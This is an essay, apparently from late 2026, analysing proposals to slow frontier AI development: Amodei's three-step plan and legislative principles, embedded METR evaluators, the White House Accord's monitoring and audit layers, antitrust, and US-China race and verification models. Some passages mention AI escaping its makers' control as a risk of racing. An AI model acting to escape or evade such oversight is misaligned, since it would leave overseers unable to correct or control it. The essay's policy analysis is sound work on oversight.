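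This is a reasonable argument about alignment research, but a slowdown also needs things that don't require a powerful model, such as an antitrust exemption, trained inspectors and a way to keep track of chips. Governments could have worked on these since 2023. If they had, the tools that the July signatories asked for might already have existed.

The companies asking for this had defended competing, but as models of AI races show, a chief executive can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Politics probably affected the timing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the midterm elections were less than two months away and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. By asking for moderate rules, the companies might avoid harsher ones.

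### Three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer lets outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, so that they can check what it is really doing.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law requires it.
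3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

For the third step, Amodei ranked four possible agreements from easiest to hardest, as described in The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. Governments could ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could also test models before release, limit the speed at which AI improves itself, or substantially slow all AI development. Amodei thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage by limiting self-improvement, and compares such a limit to treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles but left each country with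 enough to deter an attack.

Including China was a change of emphasis. In his June essay, Amodei had described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies using export controls to keep autocracies out, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

### How rivals and governments replied

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

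They meant different things by slowing down. Altman expected progress to stay rapid but be slower than it could be, because safety measures take time. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding models would do little about Amodei's first worry, that AI is speeding up AI research.

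President Trump rejected the idea. WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he later called the warnings "a hoax" during a phone call with Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who also thinks the risks are overblown. But Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett described Amodei's steps as "actually pretty sensible", according to The Business Times' *'Whoever wins AI wins'*.

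David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He is right that they don't legally need permission, but a company that slows its own work bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit.

China's foreign ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global cooperation on AI. The state-run *Global Times* pointed to Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China and called his essay a "Cold War playbook". The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's computing power. Amodei's plan doesn't fully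 answer her, because the restrictions he wants in order to preserve a lead that gives American companies time to be careful also give China a reason to see any slowdown as a way of holding it back.

The two governments did agree on something less ambitious. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, he and Trump established a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The channel could stop an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds. Trump told reporters the same week that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes".

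### What has actually changed

Most of the plan is still a proposal:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **METR staff working inside Anthropic** | In place since October |
| **Evaluators inside OpenAI** | Promised, and only partly delivered |
| **Internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight at six companies** | Promised voluntarily in the White House Accord |
| **A later training run, and a 14-day wait before new models help with capability research** | Adopted by Anthropic alone |
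| **American and Chinese channel for AI incidents** | Agreed by both governments |
| **Compulsory audits, longer waiting periods and capability thresholds** | Proposed by Amodei as law |
| **A limit on the whole industry's speed** | Not agreed |

The evaluators are the most useful of these for a joint slowdown, because companies won't keep to a shared limit for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are cheating. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on October 15 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. The METR employees can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval.

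Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside groups. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish freely. METR, the only group at the highest level, also has access like an employee's. Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in a few categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

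Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for an agency that can punish the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and can only publish its findings. Anthropic also treats details of its computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and a rival could use those details to tell whether Anthropic was slowing down. An evaluator could avoid disclosing them by reporting only whether a company had kept to an agreed limit, just as an accountant can approve a company's books without publishing every invoice. The companies would first have to agree on a limit and on how to measure it.

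They came closer to agreeing on audits. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29 ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for all AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems.

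The accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as already a success. *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, from IANS, quotes the text as saying that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which gives them a forum for discussing common rules.

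### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30 Amodei published a second essay with five principles for a law. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or licensed testers examine models and can block both releases and internal training.
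3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. Developers wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Developers can't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Only the last two directly slow anyone down, and the first three would help enforce them. Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen.

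Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if Anthropic is six generations of models away from losing control, the waits would delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. The proposed law would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

Even those figures overstate the delay, because researchers keep working with the older model during the wait. Suppose the new model would make research one and a half times as fast. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do what would have taken about 9 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back only about 5 days. A 90-day wait sets them back 30. The wait may do more good as a chance to discover that a model is untrustworthy before it helps to build its successor.

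Anthropic's other voluntary steps look more substantial to me. Besides postponing its next training run, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. Moving them slows capability work and adds to safety work. However, Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic could reverse them.

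Mowshowitz supports the legislative principles but doubts that they are strong enough. He also wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everybody. In January Amodei said he would prefer a pause if all competitors joined, but in his November essay he calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He mentions the benefits of AI, his belief that developers can build it safely, and the danger from authoritarian states. If the benefits alone are enough for him to reject a universal pause, better verification wouldn't change his mind.

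### Antitrust, investors and incumbents

An agreement between leading companies to slow down could break antitrust law, and four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement of this kind. Amodei wants the government to exempt some kinds of coordination from antitrust law. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can do a lot for safety alone, but coordination would help most in agreeing on a common speed, which also carries the greatest legal risk.

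Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies in one country would set the limits for a technology that affects everyone. He doesn't think "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should write the rules. A law like the one Amodei outlined in November would address much of this objection. If a legislature sets the limits, the companies have to obey them but don't have to negotiate them with one another, and people outside the industry can influence them.

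Planned share offerings make it financially harder for AI developers to slow down. Altman postponed OpenAI's offering until at least 2027, saying it would be better to do the safety work as a private company. But according to Basu, OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors will expect growth too. Anthropic went ahead with its own offering. In its prospectus, the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

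A delay would be costly at such valuations even if no company gained on another. Investors who require a return of 10% a year should value a company about 5% lower if all its profits arrive six months later, which is nearly $100 billion for a company worth $2 trillion. A shared rule removes the fear of losing to a rival but not this cost, so a company with impatient shareholders may support pacing in principle and oppose every specific limit.

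Sacks suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted rules to protect them from newcomers. Trump suggested instead that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders into bankruptcy. Whether regulation protects or hurts the leading companies depends on the rule. Audits cost a small company more in proportion to its size, although Amodei would apply his rules only to companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period holds back whoever has the best model and lets the others catch up. A capability threshold is more likely to protect the leading companies, because it could stop a newcomer from overtaking those that are already just below it.

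Sacks also thought that the companies feared lawsuits over damage caused by their models. They have good reason to, but Amodei wants them to remain liable even when they comply with the new rules. A company that mainly wanted legal protection would have asked for compliance to shield it from liability.

### Would China win?

House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that emergency regulation would make the United States lose the AI race to China. Many people who worry about AI safety share this fear, and it is the best reason left for American companies to keep racing.

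Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give the country that had it a decisive military advantage, and that China could catch up by stealing American research and building data centres quickly. He therefore wanted much tighter security and, eventually, a government project. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because the United States could spend part of a two-year lead on alignment, whereas a lead of only two months would force it to rush through the most dangerous stage.

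Amodei agrees with much of this argument. In Anthropic's statement on the 2025 AI summit in Paris, he put democratic leadership in AI first among the issues governments needed to address. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that aren't slowing down will pass them.

Amodei thinks that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to Parekh, and ChinaTalk estimates the lead at 6 to 7 months. Trump claimed "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and added that some people say two. The larger the lead, the more the United States can slow down without losing it, so Trump's figure supports pacing better than Amodei's does.

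A modest slowdown also uses up a lead much more gradually than a pause. Suppose both countries have been moving at the same speed and China keeps going at that speed:

| American speed, compared with before | A 6-month lead lasts | A 12-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Three-quarters** | 24 months | 48 months |
| **Half** | 12 months | 24 months |
| **Stopped** | 6 months | 12 months |

This probably exaggerates how quickly China would catch up, because Chinese developers learn from American ones. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan assumes that a follower six months behind initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas and the rest from its own research. As it catches up, it has less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to draw level with a leader that has stopped, twice as long as in the table.

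But one of Gan's results supports people who fear slowing down. In his model, some domestic rules make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world. These include a monthly ceiling on risk and a delay before new models can help with AI research, much like Amodei's waiting period. Both rules slow the leader mostly towards the end of the takeoff, when the follower can catch up while both countries have very capable AI. Gan assumes, rather than measures, that the follower learns about safety only half as fast and keeps racing. If he is right, a waiting period in one country could do harm, but the result would be weaker if the follower took safety more seriously.

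### Racing for a decisive advantage

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence defeats itself, because the dangers of war, loss of control and tyranny grow with the reason to race. A country has a reason to race if it believes superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But a rival that believes the same thing has a reason to attack before the race is over. A technology powerful enough to defeat any army could also escape its makers' control, and a government that controlled it might no longer have to answer to its own citizens.

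They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where cheating pays whatever the other side does. Some invented payoffs for the United States show the difference:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 7 | 3 |

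Racing against a restrained China is worth only 7 to the United States, because the winner still risks war and loss of control. The United States therefore does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than an even chance that China will do the same. Verification can greatly reduce the trust this requires. If inspectors would catch Chinese cheating early enough for the United States to respond, the US payoff from holding back while China cheats rises from 0 to 2, and the required chance of Chinese restraint drops to 25%.

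The weak point is the value of 7 for winning alone. A government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated might put it at 12, and then it will race whatever it expects China to do. Trump calls the dangers a hoax and expects "a winner and a loser" with no second place. Katzke and Futerman's argument can't persuade him unless he changes his mind about the risks, although the danger of a Chinese attack doesn't depend on whether AI could escape control.

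I think the best case for racing is the middle position that advanced AI might greatly strengthen a country's economy and armed forces without letting it defeat everyone else. A rival would then have less reason to start a war to prevent this, and a lead would still be valuable. But coming second by a few months would be a setback rather than a catastrophe, so avoiding it would justify fewer risks.

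*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They predict that a state would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate the world through AI. It could start with cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They still want the United States to compete, while deterring attempts at domination, keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and building up its own chip industry.

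Their argument undermines Aschenbrenner's plan, because a government project in a few huge data centres would be an obvious target for sabotage. But sabotage is a dangerous substitute for an agreement. A country that bombs a data centre because it has misjudged its rival's progress may start the war it wanted to prevent. That mistake would be easy to make, since the most capable models are unreleased. Deterrence therefore needs reliable information about the other side just as much as an agreement does.

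The power of the winning government should worry Americans as well as foreigners. *The Decoder* observes that Amodei's June essay presents the state both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of AI-powered tyranny. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises his reasons for helping the United States stay ahead, and notes that he expects AI to make total surveillance and huge swarms of armed drones possible. Amodei can reply that a democracy is less likely than a dictatorship to misuse such powers, which is probably true, but only while its courts and elections can still restrain the people who hold them.

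### Why an agreement gets harder to check

Trump told reporters that he wouldn't share information with China because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." Arms control researchers know this problem well. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help the other side steal a technology or plan an attack.

During a pause in AI development, both countries keep adding chips, so a country that cheats later can advance faster than if it had cheated at the start. Amodei's comparison with missile treaties leaves out this added difficulty, because a country that breaks a missile treaty after two years builds missiles about as fast as it would have on the first day.

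The leader has to discover the cheating and respond before the follower catches up. In Gan's model, this warning time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.74 months after two years. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they have a 93% chance of catching it within 12 months but only a 74% chance within six. To get back to 93%, they would have to raise the monthly chance to 36%, which would require more inspectors and more intrusive inspections.

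At some point the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. In Gan's main example this happens when the warning time falls to about 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Several things change the date:

| Conditions | How long voluntary cooperation can last |
|---|---|
| **Main example** | 18.9 months |
| **Both countries also do equal, verified safety research** | 25.5 months |
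| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 months |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It can't start |

These dates are only illustrative, because they depend on how much Gan assumes the agreement is worth to each country. But they cast doubt on long pauses that rely on the original inspection arrangements. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. That is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The two governments would need to make monitoring much cheaper or keep strengthening it.

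They could also limit the number of chips. In Gan's equations, the warning time shrinks during a pause only because computing power grows, so capping computing power would keep the warning time constant. Chips are also easier to count than ideas. Agreeing on each country's share would be the difficult part. The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Gan finds that a follower six months behind could catch a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader, and that deterring such a follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A cap that kept China far behind in computing power would therefore be easier to verify, but China would have less reason to accept it.
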